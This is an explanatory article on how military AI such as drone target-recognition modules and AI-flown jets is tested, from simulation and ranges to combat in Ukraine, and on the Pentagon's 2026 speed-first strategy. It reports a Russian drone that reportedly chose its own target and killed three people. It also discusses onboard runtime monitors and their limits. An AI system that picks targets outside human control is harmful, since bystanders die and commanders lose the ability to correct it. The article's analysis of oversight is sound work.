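# Testing safety-critical AI in simulation or on live operations under competitive pressure

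## How safety-critical AI is tested, from simulation to live use

Safety-critical AI is AI whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. Examples include software that steers a driverless car or picks out targets for an armed drone. Developers learn a good deal about such systems from simulation, which tests them against a computer model of their surroundings, with or without the real hardware attached. A developer whose simulator is poor can improve it, pay for closed trials with real equipment, or put the system into live use and learn from what happens.

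Building a better simulator takes time and skilled people, and closed trials take money, while real use provides realistic conditions immediately. A live operation is real use, such as combat, public traffic or the open internet, where the outcomes affect people outside the test. Live testing means using a live operation to find out whether a system works before anyone has shown this by other means. It appeals most to companies with close rivals and armies at war. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reports that Ukraine's 429th Achilles Unmanned Systems Brigade and the manufacturer Tencore tried out an AI navigation system for ground robots in combat. Whether such a trial meets this definition of live testing depends on how much the people running it already knew from closed trials.

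### From recorded images to full use

The example used throughout is a drone module that recognises vehicles. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a compact computer for running AI models on board a machine, and unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage of a Russian drone. The software marks the areas of each camera frame that resemble a vehicle and gives each a label and a confidence score. The person watching sees each marked area as a box on the screen. A speaker quoted in Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (roughly, "Found it, hit it, now without an operator") describes the AI drawing a box around a target a kilometre away that the human may not see at all. Depending on the design, the operator then decides what to do, or the drone steers itself towards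 the box.

Testing usually begins with recorded images in which people have already marked the vehicles. Engineers run the model on these images and count its errors. Suppose that 1,000 images contain 200 armoured vehicles, and the model reports 190, of which 171 are real. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 171/190, or 90%. Its recall, the share of actual vehicles that it finds, is 171/200, or 85.5%. With low recall, the user mostly misses targets, while low precision endangers bystanders because the model may report a bus as an armoured vehicle.

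These figures mean little if the model has trained on the same images. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) therefore requires testers to keep an independent set of data that shares nothing with the developers' own sets, that the developers never see, and that includes conditions absent from training. Raw footage can be plentiful. The company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of it from the war in Ukraine, according to Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. But labelling footage takes time and expertise. Nobody can be hurt at this step, but a recording does not react to the module, so the drone in the footage flies the same path whatever the module reports.

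In a software simulation, the module's reports steer a simulated drone, the drone's new position changes the simulated picture, and the module then processes the new picture. Engineers can run very large numbers of attacks, often faster than real time, and can include situations too dangerous to stage with real aircraft. Detailed models are expensive to build, but each additional run costs little. The runs injure nobody, but people could be hurt later if a developer relies on results that do not carry over to real flights.

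The reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the corresponding real situation. Engineers look for it through simulator validation, which means checking a simulation against real measurements for a stated purpose. The purpose matters because a simulator that predicts well how a drone flies in wind may be useless for predicting how a camouflage net looks at dusk. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends using simulation to complement live trials, not to replace them.

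A model that performs well on a desktop machine can still fail on the drone. Engineers may have to compress it to fit the smaller onboard computer, which can change its answers, and that computer may be slow. They therefore connect the real hardware to the simulation and feed artificial camera images to the onboard computer, mainly to learn how long the system takes to respond. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 15 metres during a half-second delay, enough to put the box on the wrong vehicle. These tests require a laboratory bench and real components, and they may run no faster than real time, but any accident is confined to the laboratory.

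A test range is a closed, instrumented area where testers try real equipment away from the public and the enemy. There the module is exposed to real glare, dust and vibration, and to real tanks under camouflage nets. Each flight takes up range time and crews, and aircraft are sometimes lost, so testers often start with stand-ins. The Department of Defense suggests testing aircraft software first in simulated physics, then on cheap small drones, then on the X-62A VISTA, a fighter adapted for testing, before installing it in its final airframe. The people at risk are mostly test crews and range staff, who know that a trial is under way. However, testers have to guess how the enemy would behave, because real adversaries conceal their plans and mislead anyone who studies them.

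Range trials serve two purposes, according to *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specifications. Operational testing checks whether a military system is fit for combat by having its intended users try it under realistic conditions. A module could pass developmental testing but fail operational testing because tired soldiers cannot read its display. In *Title 10—Armed Forces § 139*, Congress put a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in charge of policy and review for operational testing. The Director's office, here called the Pentagon test office, judges US weapons tests. By law, its staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons, and the Director can take views to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The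 Pentagon has since cut the office and ended its public reports, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

In shadow mode, the module runs on real inputs on the battlefield, and engineers record its outputs but nobody acts on them. A human pilot flies the mission, and afterwards the engineers compare what the module reported with what the pilot saw and did. The National Academies describe a similar practice among some makers of driverless cars, which save the data from moments when the AI and the human driver disagree. Shadow mode adds weight to the drone, uses power, and requires storage and hours of review. Because nobody acts on the outputs, the module's mistakes don't hurt anyone, although the mission itself may. But this also means that engineers can learn that the module would have chosen another vehicle, but not what would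 have happened if the drone had turned towards it.

In limited real use, the module's reports begin to affect operations, within restrictions. A commander might allow it only in areas that civilians have left, only against one type of vehicle, and only when an operator confirms every target. Developers learn how the enemy responds to the module and how people work with it, including whether operators still verify each box after fifty correct ones. Failures lead to lost drones and failed missions, and can kill the user's own troops or civilians whom the commander wrongly believed had left. The Department of Defense's test manual calls for safeguards on systems in the field, such as automatic alerts and ways to disengage the system or restore an earlier version.

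Full use removes most of the restrictions. Thousands of flights in all weathers produce far more evidence than any test range can, and they reveal failures too rare to appear in earlier trials, though proving that a failure is rare takes a very large number of flights. Collecting the evidence costs little extra if the drones are flying anyway, but anyone beneath them is at risk. The Russian drone in Katola's report killed three people after reportedly choosing its own target.

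In staged testing, a developer moves a system from simulation to closed trials to limited real use, with conditions to meet at each step. For example, the system might need to reach 95% precision on the withheld images before its first range flight. A system that fails goes back to an earlier stage, as in traditional US Air Force practice, where an aircraft that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing. The technology does not enforce this order, so a developer in a hurry can take a module straight from recorded images to the front.

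### Why learned systems are harder to test

Conventional control software follows rules that programmers wrote, and engineers often know in advance where the machine it controls will misbehave. For example, they can predict from physics that an aircraft's handling will change smoothly over most of its speed range and abruptly near Mach 1, the speed of sound. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that most learned models have no theory from which engineers could make such predictions. A small change in the input can produce a large change in the output, and failures can be scattered among ordinary conditions, well away from any known limit. The vehicle module might recognise a tank at 400 metres and at 600 but miss it at 500 because of the way a shadow falls.

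Testers cannot try every input, because nobody can list them all. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, lighting, traffic, friendly forces and enemy action combine into billions to trillions of possible conditions. Ten factors with ten settings each make ten billion combinations, which would take more than 300 years to test at one per second.

So testers sample, but standard statistical designs assume that performance between two tested points is close to performance at those points. A learned model may not behave that way, so these designs tend to make it look more predictable than it is. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Testers can look for the worst cases with an adversarial search, which uses each result to choose a next input more likely to cause a failure.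 The automated tools for this need an accredited simulator, which the developer at the start of this section lacked.

Behaviour outside the training data is even harder to predict. According to the National Academies, AI models in the field are certain to meet conditions their training did not represent. Test scores may not reveal the problem, because a model can get the right answers by relying on the wrong feature. One example in the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook is a vision system that commands a car to stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, with or without a stop sign. Similarly, a module trained mostly on tanks in muddy fields may have learned to recognise churned mud instead of tanks. It would do well on test images from the same fields but badly in a town or in snow.

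Updates also make testing harder. When engineers retrain the module on images of a new camouflage pattern, the whole model changes, and it may get worse at recognising vehicles it used to recognise. Even training twice on identical data can produce two different models. Earlier test results strictly apply only to the old version, so testers have to check the new one under old conditions as well as new ones. A system that keeps learning during use is even harder to test, because each result applies only to the system as it was at the time. The Air Force's long-standing sequence of developmental testing, operational testing and release was designed for machines that change little after release, and the National Academies conclude that it fails for AI. They recommend testing for as long as the system is in service.

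### Three meanings of "real-world testing"

Developers, soldiers and reporters use "real-world testing" to mean three different activities. The first is a closed trial with real equipment and no outsiders present, such as a range flight over parked tanks. The second is monitored use of a system already judged fit, in which engineers watch for signs that the enemy, the season or an update has made it perform worse. The third is live testing, in which a system is used on a mission to find out whether it can tell a tank from a bus.

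Monitored use and live testing can look identical from the ground, because the same drone may fly the same route while engineers save the same data. They differ in what evidence existed before take-off and whether anyone judged it sufficient. A manufacturer's statement that its module has "proved itself in real-world tests" therefore conveys little unless the manufacturer also says where the tests took place, what earlier trials had established, and who could have been hit. Limited real use counts as monitored use if earlier trials gave good grounds for trusting the module within its restrictions, and as live testing if the restrictions are being used as a substitute for missing trials.

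### Three positions

People who favour learning on live operations argue that real use reveals what simulators and test ranges miss, and that a developer who waits for better evidence may deliver the system too late to matter. People who favour simulation and staged trials first argue that developers should find as many failures as they can where no outsider can be hurt, and should expand real use only as the system meets set conditions. Supporters of independent approval want someone other than the developer or the buyer to examine the evidence and have the power to refuse approval before the system goes into use.

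## The case for testing on live operations

Officials and officers in Ukraine and the United States make the case for learning on live operations most openly. When Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, launched a testing programme for foreign weapons makers in July 2025, he described a country where "research and development happens directly on the battlefield", according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*. Supporters of this view argue that a country under attack loses more by waiting for good simulations than it gains by having them. Their argument has four premises.

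### Four premises and their weak points

One premise is that the enemy adapts faster than engineers can model it. Ukrainian drones often receive updates every three months before returning to combat, according to Oleksii Vyskub, Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, in Business Insider's *Western arms makers are lining up to test their weapons* (2026). To add a new Russian jammer to a simulator, engineers have to record its signal or capture one, measure it, write a model and check it against the real jammer. If that takes four months and the Russians change the jammer every three, each model will be out of date before it is finished. Vyskub could think of only one Western company that was ready to match Ukraine's pace.

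But results from live use go out of date just as quickly, and a drone that falls behind enemy lines gives the enemy a sample to study. Ukraine studies Russian equipment in the same way through the online portal TrophyLab. The Ukrainian Tribune's *Nearly 400 foreign companies apply for access to Ukraine's database* (2026) reports that the portal had received more than 650 registration applications by October 2026.

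Supporters also argue that only real use brings jamming, bad weather and tired operators together. On a test range, the vehicle-recognition module might cope with rain or a broken video link separately, and a rested operator might reject its mistakes. In combat, rain blurs the picture while the link drops every few seconds, and an operator in the tenth hour of a shift accepts a mistaken box after seeing one clear frame, an error that no single condition would have caused. Fedorov called combat experience something that "simply cannot be replicated in labs", according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches platform for testing Western weapons* (2025). General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, said that the few arms makers who had tried their products in Ukraine had either learned a lot or gone home because they could not compete, according to Antiwar.com's *NATO Commander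 Urges More Arms Makers To Test Their Weapons in Ukraine*.

One objection to live testing is that when several things go wrong at once, engineers often cannot tell which of them caused the failure. On a range, they can add the conditions one at a time and then together. Companies can also learn from combat without testing in it. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Ukraine will let up to 12 British defence companies train AI on 5 million frames of battlefield data inside a protected system.

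The third premise is that delay also leads to deaths. If a module would help a unit destroy the artillery that is shelling it, each extra month of trials leaves the unit under fire for another month. Suppose a system would save *b* lives a month if it works and cause *h* deaths a month if it does not, and that it works with probability *p*. Using it now instead of waiting then saves, on average, *pb* − (1 − *p*)*h* lives a month, which is positive whenever *p* is greater than *h*/(*b* + *h*). If the system would save ten lives or cause five deaths, it needs only a slightly more than one-in-three chance of working to justify immediate use. If it would save ten lives or cause forty deaths, it needs a more than four-in-five chance.

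Nobody knows *p* or *h* before testing, and a manufacturer with a product to sell or a commander short of weapons will tend to guess both favourably.

Finally, supporters say that early failures are cheaper than late ones, because a manufacturer can correct a fault that one brigade finds in a handful of drones before a ministry buys thousands. In November 2026, for example, the Ukrainian manufacturer ROBONEERS announced the first combat trials of its BULLDOG drone. A crew from the 23rd Mechanized Brigade flew four strike sorties at ranges of up to 15 kilometres and identified the drone's strengths and the parts that needed work, according to Militarnyi's *ROBONEERS' BULLDOG Drone Completes First Combat Trials with the 23rd Brigade* (2026). The account came from the company and mentions no AI on board, so the case mainly shows how small a "combat trial" can be.

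Yet if early failures cost the least, those that developers find in simulation cost even less. Four flights also reveal only common faults. A fault that occurs on one flight in ten has a 66% chance of appearing on none of the four.

### How "Test in Ukraine" works

The programme Fedorov launched, Test in Ukraine, is open to foreign makers of drones, ground robots, naval drones, electronic warfare equipment and AI products. It is run by Brave1, which the Ukrainian government set up in 2023 to connect weapons developers with investors and military units.

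Companies apply online, giving Brave1 a price, photographs and video, technical specifications and a description of the product's benefits, according to DSEI Gateway's *'Test in Ukraine' initiative attracts 45 international companies* (2025). Brave1 selects companies from this material. Free Malaysia Today's *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons* (2025) reports that Artem Moroz, Brave1's head of investor relations, told Reuters its priorities included air defence, interceptor drones and AI-guided systems. Companies bringing in drones or other military technology also need a permit from Ukraine's State Service for Export Control, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine invites foreign defense companies to test weapons on the battlefield*.

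The company then chooses who will run the trial. Innovation Agency Lithuania's *Testing opportunities in Ukraine*, a guide for Lithuanian businesses, lists two options, "Test Together" and "Leave it to us". In the first, the company takes part in the trial in Ukraine and can adjust the product on the spot. In the second, it sends the product, trains a Ukrainian team online and waits for the results. A Ukrainian-run trial better shows how soldiers will manage without the manufacturer's engineers beside them. A company-run trial allows faster repairs but also gives the manufacturer more influence over how the test goes. In either case, the company and Brave1 agree on the conditions beforehand.

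Next, testers evaluate the product at a test range in conditions close to combat, and Brave1 puts the company in touch with experienced soldiers who suggest changes. The first foreign participant was Diehl, a German manufacturer known for air defence systems. It brought a ground robot to the training ground of Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade, where Diehl's staff collected comments from soldiers who already used such machines.

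Some products then go to front-line units. Business Insider describes Occam Industries, a British startup that makes AI software for drones. Occam arrived with European-made equipment, and its software worked in early tests, but the equipment was poorly suited to the front. Brave1 introduced the company to Ukrainian manufacturers, and by May 2026 Occam had paired its software with Ukrainian drones that were about to go into combat. Supporters can cite this as quick correction of a problem that a laboratory in Britain might have missed, although Occam appears to have found the problem before its software reached the battlefield.

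After the trial, the company receives a report on the product's performance and its users' comments. Brave1 also advises on import rules, data protection and what to do with equipment damaged or destroyed in the trial. When the programme began, Moroz declined to give Reuters more detail on how it would operate or to say whether companies would have to pay.

The number of participants has grown quickly. Brave1 counted 45 applicants within about two weeks of the July 2025 announcement. Brave1's chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, told Business Insider that by May 2026 hundreds of companies had applied and dozens were testing products, some of them on the battlefield. He did not say how many had tested on the battlefield. More companies will follow, because NATO and Brave1 now offer joint grants of up to €1 million per team for air defence and counter-drone technology and require the winners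 to test their products through the programme, according to InternetUA's *Brave1 та НАТО виділяють до 1 млн євро на спільні оборонні розробки* (2026).

### On the range and at the front

Press accounts often describe the whole programme as combat testing. Euronews (2025) reported that Brave1 would take prototypes from allied countries and test them on the battlefield. But RBC-Ukraine reported the same week that, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation, foreign companies would use a training ground with conditions as close to combat as possible. Even Digital State UA's account of the launch, which places Diehl's trial on a training ground, describes the trial as taking place in "a live operational context".

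On a range, testers choose the target, set up the jammer and repeat a flight that went wrong. If a drone crashes, they can usually recover it and find out why. At the front, the Russians decide what to jam and when. The crew puts the mission first, so it may not repeat a flight or change one setting at a time, and the wreckage may lie where nobody can collect it. Testers therefore learn more about why a drone fails from range trials, and more about how the enemy responds from combat missions.

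Innovation Agency Lithuania distinguishes three routes that a manufacturer can take:

| Route | Where the product is used | Who runs the trial | What the manufacturer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Range, a free state service | Military ranges | The Ukrainian state | Official conclusions and an expert report |
| Test in Ukraine | Real or near-real conditions | The manufacturer or Brave1 | A structured report and soldiers' comments |
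| Agreement with a military unit | Active service | The unit, in coordination with the manufacturer | Operational and technical feedback |

An agreement with a unit comes closest to live testing, since the agency describes no closed trial that the product must pass before soldiers take it into action. Test in Ukraine is harder to classify, because neither Digital State UA's account of the launch nor Business Insider's article mentions a score that a product must reach on the range before it goes to the front. The programme is staged testing if a product does well on the range and a unit then tries it under restrictions, but if the range visit is only a brief demonstration, the unit finds out in combat whether the product works.

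In July 2026, Brave1 and Airbus Defence and Space signed a memorandum to test Airbus technology on the front line and feed the results directly into development, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Airbus тестуватиме свої технології в Україні* (2026).

The distinction between testing and combat use also matters commercially. Hrytseniuk told Business Insider that companies leave the programme able to say that their products have passed tests in Ukraine and, in some cases, been proven in combat. A foreign buyer may not notice the difference. Ukraine's defence ministry, in its *Battle Proven 2026* competition for startups, puts field-tested products in a different category from those that soldiers use systematically in combat.

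### The 2026 trial of AI guidance modules

In 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1 held a trial of modules that steer a drone towards a moving vehicle. Seven companies took part. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Teams had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed and were recommended for procurement, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*.

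The ministry calls this the first large-scale trial of such technology with a single scenario and clear criteria. Soldiers were already using AI guidance in combat by then, and the trial came when the ministry wanted to buy more. The ministry says the number of successful strikes with the technology had risen tenfold since the beginning of the year. A supporter of live operations could argue that this is the right order, because combat shows which technology is worth having and trials on a range then help the buyer compare suppliers. A critic could reply that soldiers spent months relying on modules that nobody had compared under the same conditions.

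The pass mark was also fairly easy to reach by luck. A module that hits on half of its attempts has a 50% chance of scoring at least two hits out of three, and one that hits on 80% has a 90% chance. Six passes out of seven suggest that the modules as a group hit more than half the time, but a single company's pass leaves its module's hit rate very uncertain.

The scenario also limits what the trial can show. The ministry's description includes one kind of target and mentions no jamming, decoys or civilian traffic. Such a trial tests whether a module can find and hit an armoured vehicle, but not whether it would avoid hitting a bus.

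The ministry says it follows ethical principles under which "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". In the trial, however, the module controlled the final approach. At 20 metres per second, a drone takes 25 seconds to cover 500 metres, and during that time the module determines which object the drone follows. The ministry does not say whether the pilot could call off the attack after letting go of the controls. A human can therefore decide to strike an armoured vehicle, but the drone can still hit a car if the module loses the vehicle behind a tree and locks on to the car instead.

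### The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, made speed the aim of American military AI in a memorandum to senior leaders, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He tells officials to measure how fast they deploy and update AI, and to report the figures every month for seven leading projects. He also wants suppliers to make their newest models available to the military within 30 days of public release, which would leave testers a month at most to recheck each new version.

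Hegseth says the department will measure success through "continuous field experimentation", by which he means giving AI to its users, collecting their comments within days, and sending out updates faster than the enemy can adapt. The phrase could cover a clerk trying a chatbot, soldiers using a targeting aid in an exercise, or a crew using that aid in combat. Hegseth does not separate these cases, so he does not directly order anyone to test weapons on live operations. But he says future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. The unclassified text contains no measure of errors or accidents, so a project leader has more reason to put a system into use quickly than to look for its faults.

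The memo's passage on obstacles is ambiguous. Hegseth tells officials to eliminate "blockers" to a list of activities that includes data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". Read literally, this could mean removing whatever delays testing, such as a shortage of test ranges. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that Hegseth counts testing requirements among the obstacles. In a speech at SpaceX's headquarters the same month, he said that the department now treats such barriers as operational risks and is "blowing" them "up" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

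Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It cannot waive the Pentagon test office's legal role, but much of what testers do follows from the department's own policy. For example, a departmental manual requires testers to keep a set of data that developers never see, and the board could probably waive that rule. Some rules may deserve to go, since a test designed for a slow-changing aircraft can waste months when applied to software. But Hegseth does not require the board to publish its waivers, and outsiders would need to know which requirements it had waived to judge whether those requirements were useful.

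Hegseth's most contested claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means how well a system's behaviour matches what the people responsible for it intend. He offers no estimate of either risk and relies on the premise that the United States is in a race, which is discussed in a later section. In terms of the sum above, he is claiming that *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h* for military AI in general.

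That may be true for many systems. If a chatbot drafts a poor letter, an official can correct it, so *h* is close to zero and waiting achieves little. But a system that helps choose targets can kill the wrong people, so *h* may be larger than *b*. Hegseth's seven projects include office software and AI agents for planning and carrying out strikes, so an average across all seven does not show how much testing the most dangerous ones need.

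One of the strategy's seven projects, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and create feedback loops that connect it with development and operations. Presumably, data from real missions would correct the simulator, and developers would test each new version in the simulator before deploying it. If this works, it weakens the first premise of the case for live testing, because engineers could model a new jammer before the enemy replaced it. Another project, Swarm Forge, has elite units and technology companies work together to find and test new ways of fighting with AI. Hegseth gave all seven projects six months to hold a first demonstration with users.

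### A tool improvised over Iran

On 12 May 2026, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads US Air Force Special Operations Command, described to a Senate committee a case in which waiting might have led to the loss of aircraft. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports his testimony about an AI tool that his staff put together on the first day of Operation Epic Fury, the US operation against Iran.

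That day the staff realised Iranian defences threatened their MQ-9 Reaper drones and other aircraft. National intelligence agencies had top secret information that could help, but the cockpits and ground control stations needed a version classified only as secret. People took 20 to 30 minutes to prepare such information and deliver it to a crew. Conley said a group of nine used AI "bots" to do this in two to three seconds. People supervised the process without handling every step.

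A drone flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 100 to 150 kilometres in the time the old process took but, by Conley's figure for the new one, 250 metres or less. A crew could therefore learn of a missile launcher in time to turn away. Conley said his command had data indicating the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days. Seck notes that hostile fire had brought down two US aircraft over Iran by then, an F-15E and an A-10.

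This is strong evidence that delay leads to deaths, but it is incomplete. Conley gave no figures for the tool's errors. The tool might miss a threat, put one in the wrong place, or send a false warning that makes a crew abandon its mission. It might also leave in a detail that reveals an intelligence source to people without clearance to see it. Each kind of error does different harm, and delivery speed does not measure any of them. To count the aircraft saved, the command also had to estimate how many it would have lost without the tool, and Conley did not explain how it did so.

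The command could have checked for errors without slowing the warnings. Analysts could have taken a sample of the tool's messages, prepared the same intelligence in the old way, and compared the two versions afterwards. Conley did not say whether anyone did this.

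## The case for simulation and staged trials first

Supporters of staged testing accept that no test range can reproduce a war. They argue that a developer should look for each fault with the cheapest and safest test that can reveal it, and should put outsiders at risk only when those tests have stopped revealing new faults. That leaves only the faults those tests missed to be found in real use, where restrictions limit the harm they do.

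### What simulation adds

A simulator can produce a rare event on demand. Suppose an armed drone's vehicle-recognition module picks the wrong target when a bus drives out of smoke beside an armoured vehicle, which happens on one flight in 10,000. A range crew flying 20 times a day would wait about 500 days to see this once by chance. Engineers with a simulator can run the scenario thousands of times overnight, varying the smoke, the angle and the speed of the bus, without putting a driver at risk.

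Simulation also helps engineers isolate causes. The earlier combat example combined rain, jamming and a tired operator. Engineers can repeat the same attack under all eight combinations of these conditions, with each one present or absent. The Department of Defense's September 2025 autonomy guidebook includes simulations in which people control simulated systems, so testers can use a real operator at the end of a long shift. A crew in combat may see the same failure, but it can't repeat the attack without the rain to check whether the rain contributed.

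The saving grows with every update, because engineers have to rerun the old tests on each new version, a practice called regression testing. In simulation, this takes little more than computer time. On a range, crews have to repeat the flights, and an army that tests in combat puts people at risk again with each version.

Simulation will still miss some faults, and staged trials limit the harm they do. Suppose an undetected fault makes the module choose the wrong vehicle in one attack in 200. An army that goes straight to 10,000 attacks can expect about 50 wrong strikes if nobody notices the pattern. If it begins with 200 attacks and stops at the module's first wrong choice, it has a 63% chance of discovering the fault after one wrong strike, or before any if an operator catches the mistake in time.

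### How a staged programme works

The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends alternating between broad tests and more accurate ones, because each has a limitation. Tests can cover huge numbers of conditions only by simplifying them, while the most accurate tests, such as exercises with the intended users, are too slow and expensive to cover many.

Engineers begin with a single component, such as the target detector and its camera, because a complete system can meet far too many situations to test at once. They run a large batch of simulations to find the conditions in which the detector nearly always succeeds, nearly always fails, or has an uncertain result. They then fly range tests mostly in the uncertain conditions, since the others would teach them little. If the range results match the simulation, engineers add components or harder conditions and start another cycle. If they don't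 match, the simulator is probably wrong, so engineers fix it and rerun the simulations.

For example, suppose the module finds 80% of vehicles hidden under camouflage nets at dusk in 100,000 simulated approaches. Testers then fly 20 such approaches on a range, and the module finds the vehicle on only nine. If its true detection rate were 80%, the chance of it finding nine or fewer would be less than one in a thousand. The engineers discover that their simulated nets hang smoothly, while real nets sag and flap. They correct the simulated nets and run all 100,000 approaches again, so a few days on the range improve the results of the whole simulation.

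The module moves to the next step when the simulator predicts the range results and those results are good enough. Repairing the simulator meets only the first condition, because the module itself may still perform poorly. In later steps, testers connect operators to the simulation, expose the real aircraft to simulated targets, use real targets on a closed range, and finally place the system in a military exercise.

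The guidebook calls for formal requirements early in a programme rather than a universal pass mark. The requirements state which decisions the system must make, in what conditions, and how testers will judge them. If they were set later, a manager under pressure could adjust them to fit a disappointing result. Testers combine the evidence from all the steps into a single argument that the system is safe and effective, and a responsible official decides whether to certify the system.

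The guidebook also recommends runtime assurance, in which a separate onboard monitor watches the AI and intervenes before it does something unsafe. Testers who have validated the monitor need less evidence about the AI itself, which can shorten a programme considerably. But this works only for dangers that the monitor can recognise. It can measure height and position, so it can keep a drone from hitting the ground or leaving a permitted area. To prevent an attack on a bus, it would have to distinguish a bus from an armoured vehicle, which is the task the module may have got wrong.

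All this takes specialists, equipment and a lot of data. According to the guidebook, the savings from fewer late repairs and failures will probably far outweigh these costs, but this is an expectation rather than a measured result.

### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

The best-known example of the method is the Air Combat Evolution programme, which DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started in 2019. In August 2020, AI agents flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another, and the winner beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how teams had to work through software simulation, simulation with real hardware, and larger modelled battles before flying a real aircraft.

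DARPA had planned to try the agents on smaller aircraft next, but it skipped that phase and saved a year or more. It could do so because it had the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. In effect, DARPA replaced the skipped phase with a safety pilot on board who was ready to take control.

In December 2022, four teams flew their agents on the X-62A against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not say what the differences were, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate the simulator was.

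The X-62A made 21 flights for the programme between December 2022 and September 2023, in three periods. Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 per flight. A team can change software that quickly and still fly safely only if it can check each version on the ground. The count does not show how many changes corrected faults, since engineers also rewrite code to add abilities.

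In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft practised defensive manoeuvres, then offensive ones, and then flew nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, they were little more than a second from collision, too little time to rely on a safety pilot alone. The agents also had what the programme calls "safety trips", software limits that keep the aircraft within its permitted range of flight and away from the ground and other aircraft. A speaker in a DARPA video, quoted by TWZ, said the agents broke none of the training rules.

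Later work has developed both the safeguards and the aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a week of X-62A flights with a runtime monitor that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller as the aircraft nears a limit. The monitor completed all 14 planned tests, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that lets the pilot on board switch between human and AI control.

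These flights show that staged testing can take a learned system from simulation to a fast jet flying against a human opponent without an accident. They are weaker evidence of how such a system would perform in war, because the F-16 pilot followed training rules that an enemy would ignore. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* also notes that the X-62A does not test agents in contested environments, such as those with jamming. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed DARPA's later work, said in July 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in warfare and how far people could trust it.

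### The combat drones of 2026

The US Air Force is testing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics makes the YFQ-42A and Anduril makes the YFQ-44A. Both are semi-autonomous, meaning they fly themselves but take orders from a human operator.

In July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target". The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* describes the preparation. The aircraft first carried an inert missile so engineers could measure how the extra load affected its handling. They then checked the data link between aircraft and missile and tested, in a simulated environment, whether the aircraft carried out an operator's commands precisely. The test team also refined and validated the models it needed to fire safely.

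The aircraft, the missile and the airspace were real, but the target existed only as data. Such a test can show whether the missile separates cleanly, whether the link keeps working during the launch, and whether the missile receives its target data. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the missile "was tracking the target". Nobody had to fly a target aircraft, and engineers could place the simulated one anywhere. However, a digital target turns, reflects radar and jams only as its programmers have specified. The shot therefore provides little evidence about whether the drone and its missile could defeat a real fighter whose pilot was trying to escape.

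The YFQ-42A followed in November, firing the same type of missile from an internal bay at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). It fired later than its rival partly because a YFQ-42A had crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April. The aircraft was a total loss, but nobody was hurt. General Atomics paused flights but continued ground tests while it and the Air Force investigated. They found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Flights resumed on 20 May, 44 days after the crash, once "technical authorities" had endorsed a software correction, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company does not name these authorities or say what evidence they required.

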